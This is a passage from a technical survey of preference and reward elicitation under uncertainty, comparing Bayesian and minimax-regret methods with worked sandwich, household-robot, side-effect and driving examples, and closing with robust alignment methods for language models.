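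One version of the hybrid chose its questions using a rough approximation of that distribution, built by hand from three uniform distributions. With this version, the true loss reached zero for every user within four questions. Another version used a single uniform distribution over all possible utilities. Its bound and true loss also fell very quickly, while random questions did very badly.

This result is encouraging for the hybrid, but the test was easy. The even prior was vague and did not point to the wrong utilities. The program also used it only to choose questions, and recommended flights by minimax regret. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much a Bayesian program loses when it recommends options under a wrong prior.

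We can calculate this for the sandwich shop. Suppose a flavour lover comes in and answers "ham or duck?" a fixed number of times, again with a 20% error rate. The table gives the customer's average loss if the program then uses the first manager's prior, the second manager's prior, or Γ-minimax regret with both. (When ham and cheese tie under P₁, it picks ham.)

| Questions | P₁ | P₂ | Both priors |
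|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.60 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 2.58 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.47 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The second manager's prior is wrong for this customer. Four answers remove more than half of the loss it causes, and ten remove about 92%. Keeping both priors is much safer at the start, but after two questions the customer still loses almost ten times as much as under P₁. For a bargain hunter, P₁ is the wrong prior, and the loss before any questions is 6.2 points.

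But these numbers assume that the program asks the questions. A Bayesian program that uses P₂ and looks only one question ahead would not ask any. At a 20% error rate, no single answer to any comparison of two sandwiches would change its recommendation from cheese, so it calculates that every question is worth zero. The flavour lover then loses 3.6 points, however many questions they are willing to answer. This failure to ask is a better argument for keeping a set, or for using a hybrid, than the slow correction shown in the table.

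In the reward-learning experiment described in the first section, a milder mistake in the prior also put the learner at a disadvantage at the start.

### Robust questions against other methods

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* compares methods of choosing questions more broadly. Its motivating example is a Los Angeles agency that allocates housing to homeless people and must balance fairness against efficiency. The goal is to find the questions that lead to the best guaranteed recommendation after about ten answers.

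In the offline setting, the program chooses every question in advance, which is useful if the interviewer has no computer or wants to compare different people's answers. In the online setting, it chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. In both settings, the person's answers can be wrong by a small amount of utility, and the overall limit on these errors grows with the square root of the number of questions.

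Most of the tests aimed for the highest worst-case utility, as maximin does. The researchers scaled this utility so that 0 is what the program can guarantee without asking anything and 1 is what it could guarantee if it knew the person's utility function. In the offline setting, one well-chosen question raised the guarantee to 0.62 and ten raised it to 0.78, so one question provided most of the benefit. One random question raised it to 0.25, and ten raised it to 0.56. Finding a set of ten well-chosen questions took over two hours of computing, which is acceptable for a housing policy that an agency will use for years.

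The online experiments simulated 50 people for each randomly generated problem and compared the proposed method with five others. The most relevant of these is the ellipsoidal method of Sauré and Vielma, which updates by Bayes' rule. The table shows the average guarantee and the average true rank of the recommended option, where 1 is best.

| Questions | Guarantee, robust | Guarantee, ellipsoidal | Guarantee, random | True rank, robust | True rank, ellipsoidal | True rank, random |
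|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 11.59 | 11.35 | 13.72 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 5.65 | 7.53 | 10.26 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 4.39 | 4.62 | 7.18 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 4.32 | 4.00 | 7.05 |

As expected, the robust method gave the best guarantees, since it chose its questions for that purpose. The true ranks are a fairer test because neither method optimizes them directly. On that test, the robust method was ahead from the second question to the ninth and slightly behind after the tenth. In these simulations, then, caution did almost no harm to the average result. It also improved the worst results. After ten questions, the option recommended to the unluckiest people ranked about 14th, compared with 19th under the ellipsoidal method.

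Ranks don't measure how much utility people lost, because the fourth-best option may be almost as good as the best or much worse. The Bayesian ellipsoidal method was also still improving quickly at ten questions, while the robust method had nearly levelled off, so a longer interview might have favoured the Bayesian one.

A repeat of the online test used smaller problems and had minimax regret as its goal. Averaged over all numbers of questions, the guaranteed regret was 0.31 for the robust method, 0.41 for the ellipsoidal one and 0.54 for random questions. The average true ranks, in the same order, were 1.72, 1.95 and 2.56. Choosing all the questions in advance gave a worst-case regret of 0.51, compared with 0.66 for random questions.

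They also measured what happens when a program pursues the wrong kind of guarantee:

| Goal when choosing questions and recommending | Worst-case utility (higher is better) | Worst-case regret (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case utility | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Each program did best by the measure it was designed for. The differences are modest, but a maximin program won't necessarily give low regret.

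Using a set of utility functions instead of a prior doesn't necessarily require more questions. In the comparison by Escamocher and colleagues, strict minimax regret needed fewer questions than the Bayesian program, although it was much less accurate. Seeking a strong guarantee or allowing for mistakes adds questions.

### Tests with real people

Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, studied 40 people to see whether they were willing to accept a recommendation based on the worst case, which simulated users can't show. UTPREF recommends rental listings to students. It keeps an incomplete generalized additive utility function for each student and uses minimax regret to choose the listing.

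The study examined how well the system found the best listing or one close to it, whether users understood and accepted minimax regret, and whether asking questions that are valid in decision theory leads to more accurate estimates of what people want. These aims cover how well the regret-based method works, but not how it compares with using a single prior.

Simulated users also never get tired, whereas the people who dropped out of the heart-transplant study quit after about eight questions on average. At a 20% error rate, the managers' disagreement alone adds about four questions. A customer who leaves before the managers agree has answered the extra questions and still gets the compromise.

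## Eliciting reward functions for robots and AI systems

Most of the options so far have been things to choose once, such as a sandwich or a rental car. A robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it may face. A reward function represents the owner's values by assigning points to each action in each situation.

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a list of states, a list of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead is worth γᵗ times the same reward now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

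*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) explains why people find rewards hard to specify. They have to turn their preferences into exact numbers, one for every action in every state. They may also confuse an immediate reward with long-term value, since a state can seem good only because of what it leads to.

### Regret over policies

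Suppose a household robot can tidy, which earns 3 points an hour, or vacuum, which earns v points. The program's only information about v is that it is between 4 and 10. Vacuuming drains the battery, so the robot must recharge for the next hour, which earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9.

To value a policy, we count how often it takes each action, giving later actions less weight. Always tidying gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 discounted hours of tidying. Vacuuming whenever the battery is full gives 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26 hours of vacuuming and 4.74 of recharging. Regan and Boutilier call these counts visitation frequencies.

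The value of a policy is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. This is the same weighted sum as in the sandwich example, with frequencies in place of scores and rewards in place of weights. If f and g are the frequencies of two policies and r is the reward function, the regret of choosing f instead of g is r·g − r·f.

| Policy | Value if v = 4 | Value if v = 10 | Max regret |
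|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum when charged | 21.1 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| Always tidy | 30.0 | 30.0 | 22.6 |

Vacuuming is therefore the minimax-regret choice. Regan and Boutilier also allow policies that choose at random, and choosing the vacuuming policy with 72% probability would lower the max regret to 6.4.

The example also shows how an owner can confuse reward with value. Recharging earns no reward itself, but an owner might give it 2 points because it makes vacuuming possible. The program would then count that benefit twice, which would add 9.5 points to the value of the vacuuming policy.

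### Why the computation is hard

Even a problem with only 10 states and 5 actions has 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, policies that assign one action to each state.

Ordinary planning avoids checking them all by working backwards one step at a time. This doesn't seem to work for regret, because an adversary who could choose rewards separately at each step would be too powerful. In the household example, the adversary could set v to 4 in one hour and 10 in a later one, although the owner has only one reward function.

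Regan and Boutilier instead use constraint generation, as in the car-rental problem. Each rival on the list is now a reward function paired with the best policy under it. Finding a rival that gives higher regret requires solving an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, so it is practical only for small problems.

Allowing fractions instead of only yes or no makes the search much faster. In random tests, the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. But the faster method can miss the worst rival, so the regret it computes may be too low to be a guarantee.

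### Asking about rewards

The program can ask a bound query about a single reward, such as whether v is at least 7, and can phrase it as a standard gamble. If the answer is yes, vacuuming is certainly the better policy and the regret is zero. If the answer is no, the program switches to tidying, with a maximum regret of 6.8.

Regan and Boutilier adapt the current-solution strategy by multiplying the gap between the bounds on each reward by how often the recommended policy or its rival earns that reward. The next query is about the reward with the largest product. If the robot can't reach the cellar, the product there is zero, so the user never has to say what a clean cellar is worth.

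They tested this on 20 random problems and on a problem of dividing computing resources between two servers as demand changes.

| | Random problems | Server problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown rewards | 50 | 900 |
| Questions until regret was zero or almost zero | Under 100 | About 200 |
| Questions per reward | Under 2 | Under 0.25 |

In the random problems, the policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions served to prove it. In the server problem, the program asked about only 12% of the rewards.

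The current-solution strategy also left most of the reward function unknown. At the end of the random tests, the total width of the remaining reward ranges was still 68% of the original. The strategy of halving the largest gap cut that width to 16% but reduced regret more slowly. With minimax regret, the current-solution strategy even produced better worst-case rewards than programs that used maximin, except in the earliest stages, because its questions were more informative.

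These tests used simulated, error-free answers, but a real person may struggle to value one action in one state. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini assume only that the rewards can be ranked, and have a tutor compare sequences of rewards when the program needs more information.

### Keeping only the policies that could be best

Xu and Mannor proved that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) reduces the computation by using the fact that the adversary's policy is always nondominated, meaning that it is the best policy under some possible reward function. This is why we could leave fish out of the list of rivals in the sandwich example.

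Once the program has a list of these policies, it can find the worst rival by solving one small linear program for each policy. The length of the list depends mainly on how many numbers specify the reward function. In problems with 64 states, the averages were as follows.

| Numbers in the reward function | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
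| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Adding states mattered much less. With a simple reward function, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies from 3 to 11.

The program can also use an incomplete list of policies. Suppose that, under every possible reward function, the best policy on the list is within ε of the best overall. Regan and Boutilier prove that the calculated minimax regret is too low by at most ε, and that the recommended policy's max regret is within 2ε of the lowest achievable. In tests with 256 states, the error in minimax regret fell below 2% with 500 policies, and each calculation took under 0.4 seconds. RIGA, the genetic algorithm described earlier, also uses an incomplete list of rival policies but has no such bound.

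To use this bound, the program needs the value of ε. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, divide the possible reward functions into regions according to which policy on the list is best. Within a region, the error is largest at a corner, so the program only has to check the corners. It adds to the list the best policy for the corner with the largest error, then repeats the process.

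In the household example, suppose the list contains only the tidying policy. The error is zero at one corner, v = 4, and 22.6 at the other, v = 10. The program therefore adds the vacuuming policy, which reduces the error to zero.

The list can also change while the person is answering. Each answer rules out some reward functions, so some policies can no longer be best. The program replaces them with others.

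Regan and Boutilier tested this on a model of a system that helps people with dementia complete tasks such as washing their hands. At each point, the system can wait, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. The unknown reward function, specified by 12 numbers, weighs progress against delay and the burden of interrupting the person. A caregiver would answer the questions.

The program used a list of policies short enough to calculate regret within a second, which meant including under 5% of the nondominated policies. It was assumed to have ten seconds to update the list while waiting for each answer. About 12 questions cut the regret bound to 20% of its starting value, and the program found the optimal policy after about 60. With a fixed list, reaching 20% took almost 35 questions, and the bound then stalled at about 18%.

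Twelve questions about the value of prompts and delays seems manageable for a caregiver, but sixty is a lot to ask. However, the answers were again simulated, and the guarantee also depends on the model correctly predicting how the person with dementia will respond to prompts.

### Asking which side effects are acceptable

A robot's owner may care about things they forgot to mention. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) consider a robot that knows its goal but not what else it may change. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it isn't sure about. It leaves every feature in the last group unchanged unless the owner gives permission.

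In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch. It could cross a carpet and make it dirty, or open a door and perhaps move a box. Suppose it can interrupt its owner once, to ask about two features. These are invented times for each route:

- Crossing the carpet takes 4 minutes.
- Opening the door and moving box 1 takes 6 minutes.
- Opening the door and moving box 2 takes 7 minutes.
- Opening the door and walking around the boxes takes 9 minutes.
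- A long route that changes nothing takes 15 minutes.

The regret of a question is the time the robot could have saved by asking a different one. The table shows this regret for three questions, depending on what the owner would allow.

| Features asked about | Only carpet allowed | Door and box 1 allowed | Door and box 2 allowed | Only door allowed | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
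| Carpet and box 1 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Door and box 1 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. Asking about a box is useless unless the robot also gets permission to open the door.

Before comparing questions, the robot works out which features are worth asking about. It first plans as if every uncertain feature were allowed, and finds that it would cross the carpet. It then forbids the carpet and plans again, which gives the route through the door past box 1. It keeps replanning with different combinations of the features it has found forbidden, until no new features appear. A third box and another door are on none of these routes, so the robot ignores them. It can also skip a combination if an earlier plan already avoids every feature in it. In the switch example, it skips 11 of the 16 combinations this way.

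To choose a question about k features, the algorithm follows these steps:

1. Start a working set with any k relevant features.
2. Calculate the max regret of asking about them, and find the route that causes it.
3. Add the features that this route changes to the working set.
4. Repeat for every other group of k features in the working set, skipping any that an earlier calculation shows can't do better.
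5. When no groups are left, ask the question with the lowest max regret.

Suppose the robot starts with the carpet and box 1. The max regret of 9 comes from the route through the door past box 1, so the door joins the working set. The algorithm then evaluates the other two pairs in the set and finds that the carpet and the door are the best pair. It never has to consider box 2, because the routes that cause the max regrets don't involve it. Zhang and colleagues prove that stopping here still gives the best question of that size.

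They tested the algorithm in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten randomly placed carpets, where the robot didn't know which carpets it could dirty. The algorithm matched an exhaustive search in every case they compared, and became faster relative to that search as k grew. A greedy method adapted from Viappiani and Boutilier did almost as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets, but did worse when it could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. The new algorithm also did better on average when the owner allowed each carpet with some fixed probability, unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

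The safety guarantee comes from the rule that the robot never changes anything without permission, not from minimax regret. A poor question can therefore waste time but can't cause a forbidden side effect. However, the guarantee requires a complete list of features. If the designer forgot to include the cat, the robot wouldn't ask whether it may let the cat out.

If every known route has a side effect that might be forbidden, the robot can't start. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for the fewest questions needed to either find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

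### Comparing the paths that would be the worst mistakes

For a self-driving car, the unknown might be how a passenger weighs speed against distance from other cars. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) argue against choosing questions to learn these weights as precisely as possible, because different weights can lead to the same path. When they drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a driving problem, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values.

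If the passenger's true weights are w, the regret of path P here is the ratio of its cost under w to the cost of the best path under w. The robot considers only paths that could still be best, and shows the passenger the two for which this ratio is highest.

Suppose a path's penalty is w times its travel time plus (1 − w) times a score for how close it comes to other cars, and w is between 0.2 and 0.8.

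| Path | Time | Closeness | Cost if w = 0.2 | Cost if w = 0.8 | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 10 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 1.83 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.25 |
| Slow | 12 | 3 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 1.96 |

The middle path has the smallest maximum regret, so a current-solution query would ask the user to compare it with the slow path. The method of Wilde and colleagues asks the user to compare the slow path with the fast one, because the worst mistake would be giving the slow path to someone who should have the fast one. The same idea, applied to the sandwiches with differences instead of ratios, gives "cheese or duck?", which was also the best first question by worst-case regret.

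Two very different paths should also be easier to compare. Wilde and colleagues report that, in simulations, their method learned more efficiently than competing methods and produced easier questions. They also found that judging the robot by its paths predicted its behaviour in new situations better than judging it by its weights.

A ratio has the advantage that multiplying all the costs by a constant doesn't change it, although adding a constant does. Ordinary regret changes when the costs are multiplied, but not when a constant is added to all of them. The method also isn't entirely free of priors, because it allows for passengers who sometimes answer wrongly and estimates their weights by averaging over the possibilities, which requires a probability distribution.

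### How far these ideas have reached language models

Developers usually train language models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people to choose between pairs of replies and fit a reward model to their choices. They then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The reward model is a single estimate, but developers use it in training as if it were correct.

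Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, replace a single estimate of people's preferences with a set of possible preferences. For every pair of candidate replies to a prompt, they start from the estimated probability that people prefer one to the other. The set contains all probabilities whose total Kullback–Leibler divergence from these estimates is at most ρ. A policy's win rate is how often people prefer its replies to a competing policy's. They look for the policy whose lowest win rate, over all competitors and all probabilities in the set, is as high as possible.

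Suppose an estimated 55% of people prefer reply A to reply B. If ρ is 0.02, the true share could be between about 45% and 65%. A model that always gives A could win as little as 45% of comparisons, and one that always gives B as little as 35%. If we ignore the penalty for drifting, the best policy gives A three quarters of the time and wins at least 46.25%. A narrow lead in the data therefore doesn't justify always giving the same reply.

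The guarantee is a lower limit on the win rate that holds if the true probabilities are in the set. The rule resembles Γ-maximin more than minimax regret because it maximises the worst result.

Finding the exact solution is hard, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier game whose value is never higher than that of a slightly restricted version of the original. Under further conditions, they also prove a limit on the difference between these two values. In small games with known payoffs, their method achieved a better worst-case value on every prompt than a method that treats the estimates as correct. When they trained models to summarise text, other language models acting as judges preferred the robust version in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues say these experiments illustrate the method but don't verify its guarantee.

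Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, consider a model that keeps receiving new preference labels during training from an imperfect source, such as annotators who favour longer replies. They assume that, for every pair of replies, the source's probability of preferring one to the other is within ρ of the ideal probability.

Under this assumption, the robust loss is the ordinary loss plus the average of ρβ|h|. Here h measures how much more the training has favoured one reply than the other, relative to the original model, and β is a constant that controls the penalty for drifting from that model. Moving the preference probability for a pair of replies by ρ in the worst direction raises the training loss for that pair by exactly ρβ|h|. If ρ is 0.1 and βh is 2, for example, the extra loss is 0.2. This extra loss discourages the model from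 separating replies more sharply than unreliable labels justify.

For a simplified class of language models with a finite list of replies, Li and colleagues prove that training gets close to a point where small changes no longer improve the robust loss. The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε measures how close training must get to that point. This guarantee doesn't ensure that people will like the resulting replies.

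Neither method elicits preferences as Regan and Boutilier's does. Ahmed and colleagues protect against errors in estimates they already have. Li and colleagues collect new labels, but they draw the pairs of replies at random from the current model instead of choosing pairs to reduce the uncertainty. Their ρ also stays fixed however many labels they collect. That makes sense if the source of the labels is biased, since more labels from it would repeat the bias.

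### Using several reward models to choose questions

The elicitation methods suggest another use for a set of reward models. Suppose three reward models fit the existing data equally well and use the same scale, but differ in how they score three possible replies.

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

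The minimax regret choice is B. Its regret is largest when compared with C, so the program asks someone to compare the two. If they prefer C, only model 2 fits the answer, and choosing C leaves no regret. If they prefer B, models 1 and 3 remain, and the program switches to A, whose maximum regret is 1.

Asking only about the replies the models disagree on most would have the same weakness as halving the largest gap, because those may be replies that none of the models would choose.

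This example also avoids the main difficulties of a real language model. The first is the number of options. If each reply has 100 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies. A robot also has an enormous number of possible policies, but the value of a policy is linear in the rewards, so a program can search them systematically. A neural network lacks this structure. The program can still compare a sample of replies, but then, as with RIGA, it measures regret only over that sample.

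Deciding what belongs in the set is also hard. A caregiver can give a plausible range for the penalty on an intrusive prompt, but nobody can give one for the parameters of a neural reward model. Ahmed and colleagues say that experts or users would generally choose ρ, or that developers could calculate it from the amount of data. But the amount of data can only be used to estimate random error. Even with 100 independent answers about the same pair of replies, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and it doesn't account for a bias that all the annotators share. Reward models trained on the same answers may share a mistake, just as experts who trained together may.

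Finally, the answers come from many people. A program that removes every reward function inconsistent with an answer would have none left once two annotators disagreed about the same pair. Treating the disagreement as noise doesn't solve the problem if people want different things. Suppose a third of people rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No reward function can represent these majorities, so there is no best reply from which to measure regret.

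Ahmed and colleagues avoid this problem by using win rates. In this example, a model that chooses each reply a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any competitor, while a model that always gives the same reply can lose two thirds of them. But using win rates makes the majority's preference the goal, and a person in the minority might reasonably want the model to ask about their preferences instead.

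Side-effect questions may be easier to use with AI systems than questions about whole replies. A software agent working for one person could list the files and settings it might change, treat those changes as forbidden, and ask about the few that would save the most work. The agent would still need an accurate model of what its actions change, which is harder to build for a computer connected to the internet than for a room with ten carpets.
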